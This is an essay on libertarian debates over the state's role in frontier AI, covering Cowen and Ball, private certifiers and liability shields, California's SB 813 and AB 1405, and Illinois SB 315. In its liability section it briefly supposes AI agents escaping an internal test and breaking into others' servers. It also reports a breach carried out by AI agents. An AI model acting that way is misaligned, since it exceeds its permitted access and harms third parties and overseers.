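Cowen was not asking for such officials when he debated Francis Fukuyama in January 2026, in The UnPopulist's *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?* He said any discussion of state capacity without AI at its centre was out of date, but he was thinking mainly of economic growth. The federal government owed about $38 trillion, and voters hated higher taxes. Cowen thought an extra half or three-quarters of a percentage point of annual growth would probably make the debt manageable, and that AI and other technology offered the best chance of achieving it. He also wanted the government to adopt AI in its own work, though he doubted the Trump administration was orderly enough to do so.

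Fukuyama said the American government could no longer build large things quickly. Cowen replied that the country was building artificial general intelligence and that this had gone "amazingly well". Fukuyama objected that private companies were doing it, so it wasn't evidence of state capacity. Cowen answered that the government supported the companies and knew when to leave them alone. He praised federal policy for either overriding state laws or doing nothing, and he saw no need for a publicly funded computing network.

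Cowen stretches the term too far. A government with no competent engineers could also leave AI companies alone, so restraint is not evidence of capacity. The exchange does show that a state capacity libertarian can favour almost complete laissez-faire on AI.

Two months later, Cowen's four-sentence Marginal Revolution post *A simple model of AI governance* (2026) gave a reason for letting the state in. He trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any administration. But he predicts that if the federal government feels it has no say, it "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that should do some good for safety and give officials some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

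A libertarian who rejects all eleven propositions from 2020 could still accept the argument, as long as she agrees with Cowen's prediction about how the government will behave. He offers no evidence for that prediction in the post.

### Ball's four reasons

Ball quoted Cowen's phrase approvingly in *Before Leviathan Wakes* and set out the reasoning at more length. He describes himself as torn between libertarianism and conservatism, regards the state as a "tragic necessity", and would delete whole areas of American law. He opposes AI measures such as laws against algorithmic discrimination, rules about misinformation, most regulation of how businesses and consumers use the technology, and taxes meant to protect jobs from it. But he would let the state manage the catastrophic risk of people causing extreme damage by misusing an advanced system. He thinks that models which might help someone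 attack hospitals, banks or power plants already exist, and that biological weapons will probably become a problem soon.

He gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, so it would be better to have fewer. National defence is a central purpose of the state, so it is the state's responsibility to prevent large-scale destruction. Companies have too little incentive to prevent damage far larger than their own worth. Finally, and perhaps most importantly in his view, the state will get involved anyway.

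Ball expects the American national-security agencies to notice any model that someone could use as a weapon for or against the United States. Once they understand such a model, he expects them to try to keep it for themselves and for people they consider worthy. He treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an early example. A state monopoly on advanced AI would be an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and would deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits. So people who distrust the state should define its role narrowly before it defines that role for itself. Ball's plan would put private institutions between the government and the AI companies.

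He is hard on libertarians who deny that catastrophic risks exist. He says they have played the risks down in ever more elaborate ways as the evidence has grown clearer, and that this at best gains "a little time before Leviathan wakes". The criticism is fair against people who argue only that the danger is imaginary, because they will have no other argument and no alternative plan if officials become convinced that it is real. It is less fair to libertarians who accept the danger but think the state will handle it badly. A little time may also be worth having if companies and hospitals use it to repair their software.

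Ball's position also conflicts with Somin's advice to leave the improvement of state programmes to the many non-libertarians who already work on them. That advice seems sensible for roads or schools. But if Ball is right about the security agencies, leaving the state's role in AI to non-libertarians would mean letting the people he fears most design it.

### Application or exception

Ball's first three reasons rest on principles he already held, namely national defence and preventing harm to others. He also told a commenter on Hyperdimensional, the newsletter that published the essay, that he supports strong biosecurity protections because of the same worry about catastrophes.

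He has also said where he would stop. The word "perpetual" rules out an end date, but someone applying a principle does not need one. He also seems unlikely to have changed his view of the state in general, because he thinks the expansion of the federal government that Woodrow Wilson began and Franklin Roosevelt continued was fundamentally a mistake.

His fourth reason is harder to classify, because someone could accept it while believing that the state has no legitimate role in AI. A libertarian who wants as little state power as possible in the long run applies her principle when she accepts a small power to prevent a large one. But a libertarian who thinks that certain kinds of coercion are always wrong would be making an exception, because she would be approving one wrong to avoid a worse one. Nozick rejected what he called a "utilitarianism of rights," a theory that would violate some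 rights to keep the total number of violations down.

Overall, Ball's position applies limited-government principles. If he had given only the fourth reason, a follower of Nozick would have to call his position an exception to them. Cowen's short post relies almost entirely on that reason, but he tends to judge governments by their results, so by his own standard he is also applying a principle.

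### Whether conceding early prevents a takeover

The state could be certain to get involved and an early concession could still be pointless. It helps only if it changes what the state does later. Let *q*₀ be the probability that the state takes over frontier AI if libertarians concede nothing, and *q*₁ the probability if they accept a narrow role for it. If a takeover would do harm *T* and the narrow role itself does harm *c*, conceding is worthwhile when

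(*q*₀ − *q*₁) · *T* > *c*

Suppose a takeover would be 20 times as bad as the narrow role. To be worthwhile, the concession would then have to lower the probability of a takeover by more than five percentage points, say from 30% to under 25%. Ball could accept a smaller reduction, because he thinks the narrow role would also prevent some disasters. But if a takeover were inevitable, the concession could not make it less likely.

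A critic can apply Henderson's point about latent power to AI and argue that *q*₁ is higher than *q*₀. To play even a narrow role, the government has to hire people who understand the models, get legal access to the companies, and learn which systems matter most. A later administration that wanted to seize the technology would find much of this work already done. The concession could also weaken opposition, since libertarians who have accepted that AI is partly a matter of national defence will find it harder to object when officials say defence now requires more.

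One commenter on Ball's essay had this fear about the executive order on pre-release review, which the White House was then preparing. The commenter thought that reviewing models before any catastrophe might be exactly the overreach Ball was warning about, and that later administrations could turn a light check into full control. The order's later reputation as "de facto" licensing gives the fear some support. That reputation does not show that people like Ball caused the scheme, because the security agencies may have wanted one regardless of what libertarians said.

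Cowen and Henderson disagree about why governments take more power. Cowen thinks officials will seize control if they feel they have none, so conceding a little should calm them. Henderson thinks officials use whatever power is available, so conceding a little makes it easier for them to take more. Both could be right at different times, since a testing office might reassure officials in a quiet year and then give them the means to act in a crisis. It therefore matters a lot which powers are conceded. An office that only receives test results gains information, but one that holds copies of the models, or decides who may use them, already has much of what a takeover would require.

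The arrangement would be hardest to maintain just after a disaster. Another commenter told Ball that governments are bad at preparing for uncertain events and usually act only once a catastrophe forces them to. If so, voters might blame a disaster on the state's narrow role and demand that it do far more. Defenders of the early concession can answer that panicked legislators would at least have rules to extend, whereas without them they might hand everything to the military. Neither side has much evidence about AI, where no disaster on that scale has happened.

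### Whether the state's role would stay narrow

Ball's argument from inevitability also applies to matters that he wants the state to leave alone. A commenter on *Hyperdimensional* pointed out that job losses are likely to provoke bad policy from the left, possibly within a few years, just as security threats are likely to provoke it from the right. By Ball's reasoning, sceptics of the state should "own" that issue too and have a limited policy ready. Ball told another commenter, whom he addressed as Congressman Beyer, that it would be imprudent to design a solution to a problem that may not exist. But the libertarians he criticizes say something similar about catastrophic risk, and the argument may only briefly delay intervention over job losses as well.

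He could reply that his other reasons do not apply to job losses, since unemployment is not an attack and protecting people from competition is not a core function of the state. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it also means that the boundary depends on the argument from defence. The argument from inevitability is not enough on its own to limit the state's role to catastrophic risk.

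The line between catastrophic and existential risk is not firm either. Ball gave Beyer several reasons to doubt that AI will kill everyone. Researchers have made more progress than many expected in making AI systems do what people intend. Knowledge will stay scattered, because the owner of a chip factory, for example, will insist that his AI agents share nothing with rival factories. He also thinks the practical returns to greater intelligence are very high but not infinite. Yet he admitted that an AI system might plausibly design a biological weapon able to wipe out humanity. He answered that the same strong biosecurity measures would deal with both that danger and smaller attacks. That answer works for biology, but if some other existential danger could be stopped only by a pause, he would have to give up either his boundary or his opposition to pauses.

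Ball's definition of catastrophic risk also assumes a human attacker. In the Hugging Face breach, two months after his essay, the intruders were AI agents. A similar breach that shut down a hospital network would be neither human misuse nor an AI system trying to kill or enslave humanity. Officials would surely treat it as their concern, and Ball's arguments about defence and company incentives suggest that they should. The natural fix is to define the state's role by the size of the damage, whatever its cause, but that would give officials more to do than Ball proposed.

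A narrow role could also grow for commercial reasons. One commenter argued that controlling AI means controlling information, and that even modest rules would effectively ban open models, benefiting companies such as Anthropic. Ball had already dismissed suggestions that he was secretly pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The question became more awkward when he joined OpenAI. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), published by FAI, the think tank where he had been working, gave July 6 as his first day. He told Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), that he would help shape the company's policy on frontier AI and its internal governance.

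Less than two weeks after he started at OpenAI, Ball said that the Trump administration would eventually decide that its "best strategy" against Chinese models was to make using them legally risky. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Such a policy would help OpenAI by discouraging people from using its competitors' models. Anyone who argues that state action is inevitable can face a similar suspicion, because it is hard to tell a forecast that the state will act from a request that it should. In *That Untravell'd World*, which announced his move, Ball wrote that his employer would not direct how he speaks in public. Readers can judge the reasoning of his May essay without knowing where he works, but they have reason to be more careful with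 his later forecasts about OpenAI's competitors.

### Laissez-faire as a project to remake the world

Another objection is that Ball concedes too little to the state. In his essay he wrote that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make "new architectures of civilization" possible. This intrigued him as a classical liberal but frightened him as a conservative, because he distrusts every "top-down project to remake the world", even a libertarian one. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* turned this admission into a criticism of classical liberalism in general, arguing that a classical liberal should be hostile to such projects too.

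Classical liberals usually oppose interference in industry because they expect competition to make everyone richer and state control to end in tyranny. *Compact* replied that leaders of the AI industry predict a "permanent underclass" that will need a basic income. It added that many in the industry have adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If they succeed, leaving them alone will produce the sort of world government that classical liberals fear.

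Ball answered that he does not think a singleton is likely. He considers the Industrial Revolution the best precedent for AI. It remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted, and much of the change was imposed on people, but it eventually made life better. He accepted that a reasonable person at the time, perhaps including himself, could have opposed it. He did not claim to know whether a classical liberal of that period should have welcomed it. *Compact* called this well put and said the article was not mainly meant as a criticism of him.

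The comparison answers part of the objection, because the Industrial Revolution transformed the world without any central agency directing it. But it involved thousands of competing firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Many people in the industry also believe they are creating an instrument of world government, according to *Compact*. Whether AI resembles the earlier case depends on how concentrated the industry becomes. Ball's chip-factory example gives some reason to expect that customers will resist a single all-knowing system, but it does not show that they could resist a company with a large enough lead.

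Even if *Compact* is right about the companies, it does not follow that the state should take charge of them. A government that monopolized advanced AI would be at least as close to a singleton as any company. The objection supports preventing anyone from gaining sole control, and Ball could accept that and still fear the security agencies.

Ball (2026) has since taken up limits on power more generally in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on OpenAI's website that he presents as his own view. He says that his team will study how to restructure a free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. He opens with James Madison's question in *The Federalist* about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to stop the spread of power. Madison thought they were not, and wanted rival branches of government with the means and the motive to resist one another. Ball's plan to define the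 state's role in advance faces the same difficulty, because a law that confines officials to catastrophic risk will restrain them only if someone they do not control can enforce it.

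## Institutions designed to keep the state's role narrow

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published a year before his essay, Ball (2025) proposed to confine the state's role by having private bodies oversee frontier developers, with a small government commission above them. Winter and Bullock would have the government prepare to regulate but mostly refrain for now. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that resemble parts of Ball's plan, though neither state adopted its central bargain.

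### Certification by private bodies

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission whose main power is to license private certifiers. Its members would include the heads of technical agencies and people chosen by Congress and the president. The commission would check that each certifier is competent and independent of the industry, review it periodically, and withdraw its licence if it behaved negligently. Ball would give the commission no broad power to write rules, to stop its job from growing.

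The certifiers would write the safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would face an annual audit and, in return, get protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss) for harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

Ball drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which companies can choose their regulator but must have one. His version lets them go without one and stay under ordinary liability law. He sees this as a market test of some people's belief that lawsuits are both a lighter burden and a better way to reduce harm.

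Suppose a developer joins, and its certifier requires it to monitor customers for signs that they are planning cyberattacks. The developer passes its first audit. A customer then uses its model to break into a chain of clinics and destroy their records, which costs the clinics $200 million. If the developer followed the standards, the clinics cannot recover anything from it. They can sue the attacker, who probably has no money. But if the developer had secretly switched off its monitoring to save computing costs, it would lose its protection, because Ball's shield does not cover deceit, recklessness or gross negligence.

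Ordinary carelessness is a harder case, because Ball does not say whether the clinics could sue if the monitoring had merely fallen below the standard and the certifier withdrew the developer's certification after the attack exposed the problem. If they couldn't, they would get nothing from a company that had broken the rules. Allowing them to sue would mean that many lawsuits began with a dispute about whether the developer had complied, and the shield would then protect developers less.

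If the certifier knew about the problem and ignored it, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the shield, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, but he wants developers to be afraid of sharing a lenient certifier with a careless competitor.

The shield would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a company's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into someone else's servers, the victims could still sue.

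### Whether the liability shield is a state favour

Ball argues that the law already spares providers of other basic technologies from liability for their users' crimes. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. Liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and he thinks almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He argues that nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything the drinkers did.

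The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company usually cannot tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for others. Ball also points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Those industries could not decline the duties that came with protection, but developers under his proposal could opt out whenever the duties became inconvenient.

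The shield is also a favour from the state to developers if it removes claims that victims would otherwise win. Ball thinks some tort liability almost certainly applies to frontier developers already, so the clinics would probably lose something. Nozick would let people impose some risks if they compensated those they harmed, but a certified developer would impose the risk without paying. A rights-based libertarian therefore has good reason to reject this part of the plan, even though it reduces the role of the courts.

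Ball could answer that the developer would gain more than the victims lose. He cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other expenses. An American compensation programme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85%. But that programme still pays the injured. A similar fund, financed by certified developers, would meet much of the objection, though it would also need officials or private administrators to judge claims.

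Another problem with the full shield is that Ball later argued, in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, that companies stand to lose too little from the largest disasters. Under that shield, a certified developer would owe nothing for customers' misuse unless it had behaved very badly, so the certifier's standards would have to replace the incentive that lawsuits had provided. His 2025 paper does allow a weaker version, which fits the later essay better. In that version, the shield would cover only incidents below, for example, $500 million in damage. Above that, the developer might get a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut, or no protection at all.

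### Preparing to regulate without regulating

Winter and Bullock like the idea of private certification, but they point out that it depends on a competent government office to supervise the certifiers. Their plan, radical optionality, is mainly about building such offices. They think AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what rules it will need. Governments take years to hire experts and set up secure ways of sharing information, so they should start now. The main measures are:

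- Developers would report sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest. Independent or government auditors would later check their safety policies.
- A federal law would protect employees who warn the government about serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law. The protection in California's SB 53 covers only staff who work on catastrophic risks.
- Congress would put the federal testing body on a statutory footing and give it more money, and the government would subsidize independent testers.
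- Companies could share safety information without breaking antitrust law, and allied governments would exchange test results.
- The government would write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and could require federal contractors to follow them.
- Agencies would hire more experts and might keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies.
- Agencies would define which models the rules cover, and some rules would take effect only after a specified event.
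- Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had decided on a federal approach.

None of these measures allows an official to block a model, but Henderson's worry about latent power still applies to them. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators given new tools may start imagining problems to use them on. They reply that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies, which won't reassure someone who fears the White House. They also think the government appears to have abused its powers in the dispute with Anthropic, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list and suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

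They also consider it unlikely that skill at safety testing would help a government oppress people. This is plausible for most tests, but officials who test models' ability to break into computers also learn which models a spy agency would want.

Cost is another concern. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, because the remaining 5% could improve the most important transition in human history. This argument could justify almost any budget, but it could also justify refusing the money, because a small chance that the new offices will help a future tyrant must be multiplied by the same stakes. The case for preparation is more convincing for particular measures, such as better pay for a few dozen testers, than for unlimited spending.

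### What California and Illinois enacted

California considered Ball's bargain but dropped the part that would have attracted developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 gave certified developers what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care and later removed the presumption, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill that the state Senate passed 31–7 in January 2026 would have created a new state commission, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). The final version gave the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

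Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. SB 813 gives the agency until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own tests and methods, much as Ball wanted. But no developer has to hire a verification organization, and in a lawsuit an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. An audit that found faults could even help the victim. A developer therefore has little legal reason to volunteer for an audit, though it might want one for its reputation or to satisfy an insurer.

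AB 1405 is less voluntary. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with California's AI laws. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, but must first give it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that officials expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal body that tests AI models.

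In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the classical liberal Milton Friedman distinguished three ways a state can regulate a trade. Registration requires people to put their names on a list. Certification means the state vouches for someone's skill but lets uncertified people compete. Licensing, which he thought the hardest to justify, keeps unapproved people out of the trade. SB 813 is close to certification. AB 1405 resembles registration in that auditors do not have to pass an examination, but the power to remove them brings it closer to licensing. Both regulate auditors and give the state no power over the release of a model.

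Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

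The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a safety framework covering the required subjects and follows it. The developer writes the framework, so a company with undemanding standards could pass. Ball wanted the certifiers to set the standards. Illinois leaves victims' existing legal rights unchanged. It requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. California has such a system but does not require developers to use the auditors it approves.

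The Illinois law limits the state's role by letting developers follow federal rules instead if the federal government adopts equivalent or stricter ones, including independent audits. But the law's filing requirement could lead to a larger role. From January 2027, a large developer may not build, release or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, and paying a fee. This isn't a licence, because the agency has no stated power to reject a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous, but a later legislature could turn it into one by adding a safety condition.

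### Whether the auditors would stay independent

Both states forbid developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the auditor still wants the developer to hire it again next year. Accounting firms have the same incentive, though each may have thousands of clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a certifier with two of them as customers could lose half its income by failing one.

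Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. For decades, American regulators relied on ratings from agencies that the government had recognized, while the companies issuing the securities chose and paid the agency. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Competition between the agencies did not prevent this failure, though their customers' influence was not the only cause, because the agencies also had poor models of the housing market.

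Ball's answer is the threat to revoke a certifier's licence. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer *s* a year, the commission has a probability *r* of revoking its licence in any year, and losing the shield would cost the developer *V*. The developer saves money by choosing the lenient certifier if

*s* > *r* · *V*

If the saving is $50 million and the loss would be $1 billion, the threat works only if the chance of revocation is above 5% a year. That chance may well be lower, because even a lax certifier could go years without a disaster. *V* could also be small if developers can quickly move to another certifier. If most of the industry used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose nearly every frontier company to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate to do that, especially if they thought it would help China.

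The commission would be more credible if it could also impose smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients. Alternatively, the state could assign auditors to companies, so that an auditor would not have to please the company it audits. Either change would give officials more power, which the plan was meant to avoid.

Staff moving between auditors and developers can also lead to capture. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars individuals only from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit. It still requires people who had an important role in a company's work to wait 12 months before auditing that work. Ball suggested making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of certifiers'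 staff who come from the industry. These rules would help, but they would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

Developers may influence both the auditors and the laws. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52–5. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that OpenAI has endorsed the nearly identical laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for such a standard. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because companies have a legitimate reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois exempts small competitors, which a captured law would be expected to burden.

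The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing has no objective standards, and it warned that a register would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. Ball accepts that nobody knows the best methods yet, but he sees this as a reason to let several certifiers try different ones. His approach is reasonable when people can see and correct the mistakes a bad method produces. It is riskier for catastrophes, because people may not notice that a method is bad until a catastrophe happens.

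Another weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a reckless developer can stay out. It would still face lawsuits, but those deter least where the damage is greatest. Developers of open-weight models have a lot to gain from the liability shield, because courts might blame them for any misuse. But their models are hard to certify, because users can remove the safeguards that a certifier would want to check.

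### Who could remove the limits

Even a well-designed scheme can change after it becomes law. Supporters of a narrow role have several devices for preventing this, and they differ in who could undo them:

| Device | Who could remove it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in entry | The legislature; in practice, also agencies that buy AI | By an ordinary vote, or by making certification a condition of contracts |
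| Expiry date | The legislature | By voting to renew the power |
| Capability threshold | The legislature if it is in a statute; an agency if the agency writes the definition | Slowly by statute, much faster by regulation |
| Separation of testing from licensing | The legislature; in practice, also the executive | Easily if the same president controls both offices |
| Judicial review | The legislature for rights it created; constitutional rights need an amendment or a change of mind by the courts | With difficulty, though secrecy and delay can make it useless |

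Voluntary entry lets developers punish an overbearing certifier by leaving. But legislators can make participation compulsory, and Illinois mandated audits 15 months after Ball proposed a voluntary system. The federal government would not need a new law to pressure companies. The Defense Department already requires contractors to meet cybersecurity standards, which Winter and Bullock cite as a model for AI security.

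An expiry date requires supporters of a power to win another vote to keep it, but does not guarantee that the power will end. Congress gave the foreign surveillance programme known as Section 702 an expiry date in 2008, then renewed the programme in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though each renewal gave critics an opportunity to demand changes. The duties in the new California and Illinois laws have no expiry date.

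A threshold fixed in law limits what officials can regulate, but it can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think legislators added that figure to reassure start-ups. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, but that would also let the agency extend its own reach.

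A fixed threshold can also come to cover more companies without anyone deciding that it should. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models above the 10²⁶ operations in the Illinois law, although its revenue test will exempt the small ones from the audit duty. Neither computing power nor revenue directly measures what a model can do. A capability threshold requires someone to test the model, and the tester then helps decide who is subject to the law. The June 2026 order gives this job to federal agencies using a classified benchmark, so a company that disagrees with the agencies cannot easily show that they are wrong.

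When testing is separate from licensing, the people who find a danger cannot block the model themselves. California's new laws create a similar separation, because the state agency approves auditors but never examines the models. The separation is weak at the federal level, where the testers and the officials who could pressure a company all answer to the president. If a company believes it will lose government contracts over a bad test result, the testers have some of a licensing agency's power without the legal limits that apply to such an agency.

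Courts are harder for officials to control. In Illinois, the attorney general has to sue to collect the largest penalties, so a judge can reject the state's case before the developer pays anything. But a lawsuit can take years, and a developer may lose its lead in months. The developer may also be reluctant to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next model. Judicial review helps least with a voluntary arrangement like the June order, because a developer that gives in to informal pressure may have no formal decision to challenge.

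## The case against an exception for AI

Because a later government can undo most of these limits, some supporters of limited government would give the state no special role in frontier AI. They may accept that the technology is dangerous, but they argue that officials would know too little to control it, have the wrong incentives or become too powerful, and that people can reduce the danger in other ways.

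### What officials would have to know

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that Hayek meant more in his 1945 essay than the point readers often take from it, that an economy produces too much information for one office to process. Hayek separated scientific knowledge, which experts can state as general rules, from knowledge of particular times and places, such as a farmer's knowledge that one corner of his field drains badly. The farmer may struggle to explain how he learned this. Hayek also thought that much useful knowledge does not exist until competition creates it. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. A planner could not have looked up the demand, because it arose partly from the product.

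Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied this reasoning to AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a discovery process. A government that part-owned AI companies would have to decide which of them deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies, so officials choosing favourites then would probably have missed them.

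The Soviet Union tried to direct innovation from Moscow, where officials controlled all the work in Zelenograd, a city devoted to microelectronics. According to the IMF (2025), the city had enough scientific talent, but Soviet planners could manage only standardized operations and did badly when the technology was uncertain.

Thierer's essay is mainly about nationalization, hard and soft, although its title condemns government control in general. He would accept broad-based taxes and "generally applicable regulations". The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* goes much further, arguing that neither federal nor state officials can regulate AI effectively, because they cannot know what AI should become.

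But many safety rules don't require that knowledge. To stop a company from selling a model that gives working instructions for a nerve agent, an official needs to know only whether the model gives them. Chemists can test that, and their findings are closer to Hayek's scientific knowledge than to the farmer's knowledge. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which Thierer cites against central planning, Hayek accepted that a state may ban certain poisons or require precautions in their use if the benefits exceed the costs.

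The knowledge argument therefore rules out state ownership and detailed industrial planning, but not every safety rule. Officials need to know fairly little to administer a licence that depends on a few named capabilities. They would need to know much more to use the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast a developer's models improve, because they would have to judge what speed is safe. Even a simple test can miss a danger that appears only after millions of people have used a model.

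Another reply is that AI may weaken Hayek's argument. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) suggest that powerful AI could record local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and process far more information than past planners could. The Cosmos Institute answers that somebody still has to decide what to record. A bank manager may notice a borrower's pause, which nobody thought to measure, and sense that the borrower is hiding something. But the institute concedes that self-driving cars have learned a skill once considered impossible to teach by formal instruction, so it is risky to predict that AI cannot learn a skill. The Walkman is a stronger example for the institute's case.

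This dispute hardly affects the case for safety rules, because officials who test models for dangerous capabilities are not trying to plan an economy. It matters more for private power, because someone who accepts Hayek's argument has no reason to prefer planning by one company to planning by one ministry. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes a commentator who thinks the new central planner is more likely to be a corporation than a government. On the blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2026) reproduced a passage in which the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek against any "centralized intelligence".

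### Who gains from regulation

Even well-informed officials might favor the companies they regulate over the public. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. He decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with Congress to abolish it.

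Critics make the same complaint about AI companies that ask for regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) cites a former Palantir executive, Will Thibeau, who thinks the two companies favour rules that start-ups cannot afford and that would entrench a "duopoly". Informal controls may be worse for small companies than written rules. In Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute complains that the government's national-security review can hold up a model with little explanation. He argues that start-ups building open models, unlike rich developers, cannot wait.

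Kahn's case also shows the limits of the capture argument. He abolished the board that controlled fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft as safe, and flying is now far safer than it was in the 1970s. Capture can damage a safety regulator too. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. But a weak safety inspector is usually better than none, whereas a captured fare board may leave passengers worse off than having no board. An AI licensing agency would both regulate safety and control competition, because refusing a licence on safety grounds would also remove a competitor. The capture argument therefore counts more against licensing than against a testing office that cannot block a release.

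Officials also have reason to be too cautious. People blame them for approving a harmful product but rarely notice the good that a delayed one would have done. In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years.

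A government that wants a technology for itself has an incentive to develop it. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments will largely ignore extinction risk, because most of the harm would fall on foreigners and on people who cannot vote in the next election, and that they care much more about military advantage. He expects them to restrict private AI while they build autonomous weapons and tools for propaganda and predictive policing, much as they held back civilian nuclear power while building nuclear bombs. Regulation might then slow AI overall but give its most dystopian uses a relative advantage.

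Tabarrok also doubts that advocates can control what politicians do with their warnings. His first example is a 2023 Senate hearing at which Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. His other example is the National Environmental Policy Act, one of the environmental movement's great successes. He says it now obstructs solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects have exemptions.

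A commenter on the post, cousin_it, asked why anybody should trust companies instead, when they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies take better account of the future than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust his soil, since that would lower the price of his farm. But that price may hardly change if his pesticide poisons the river downstream. Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company, as in Ball's cyberattack example.

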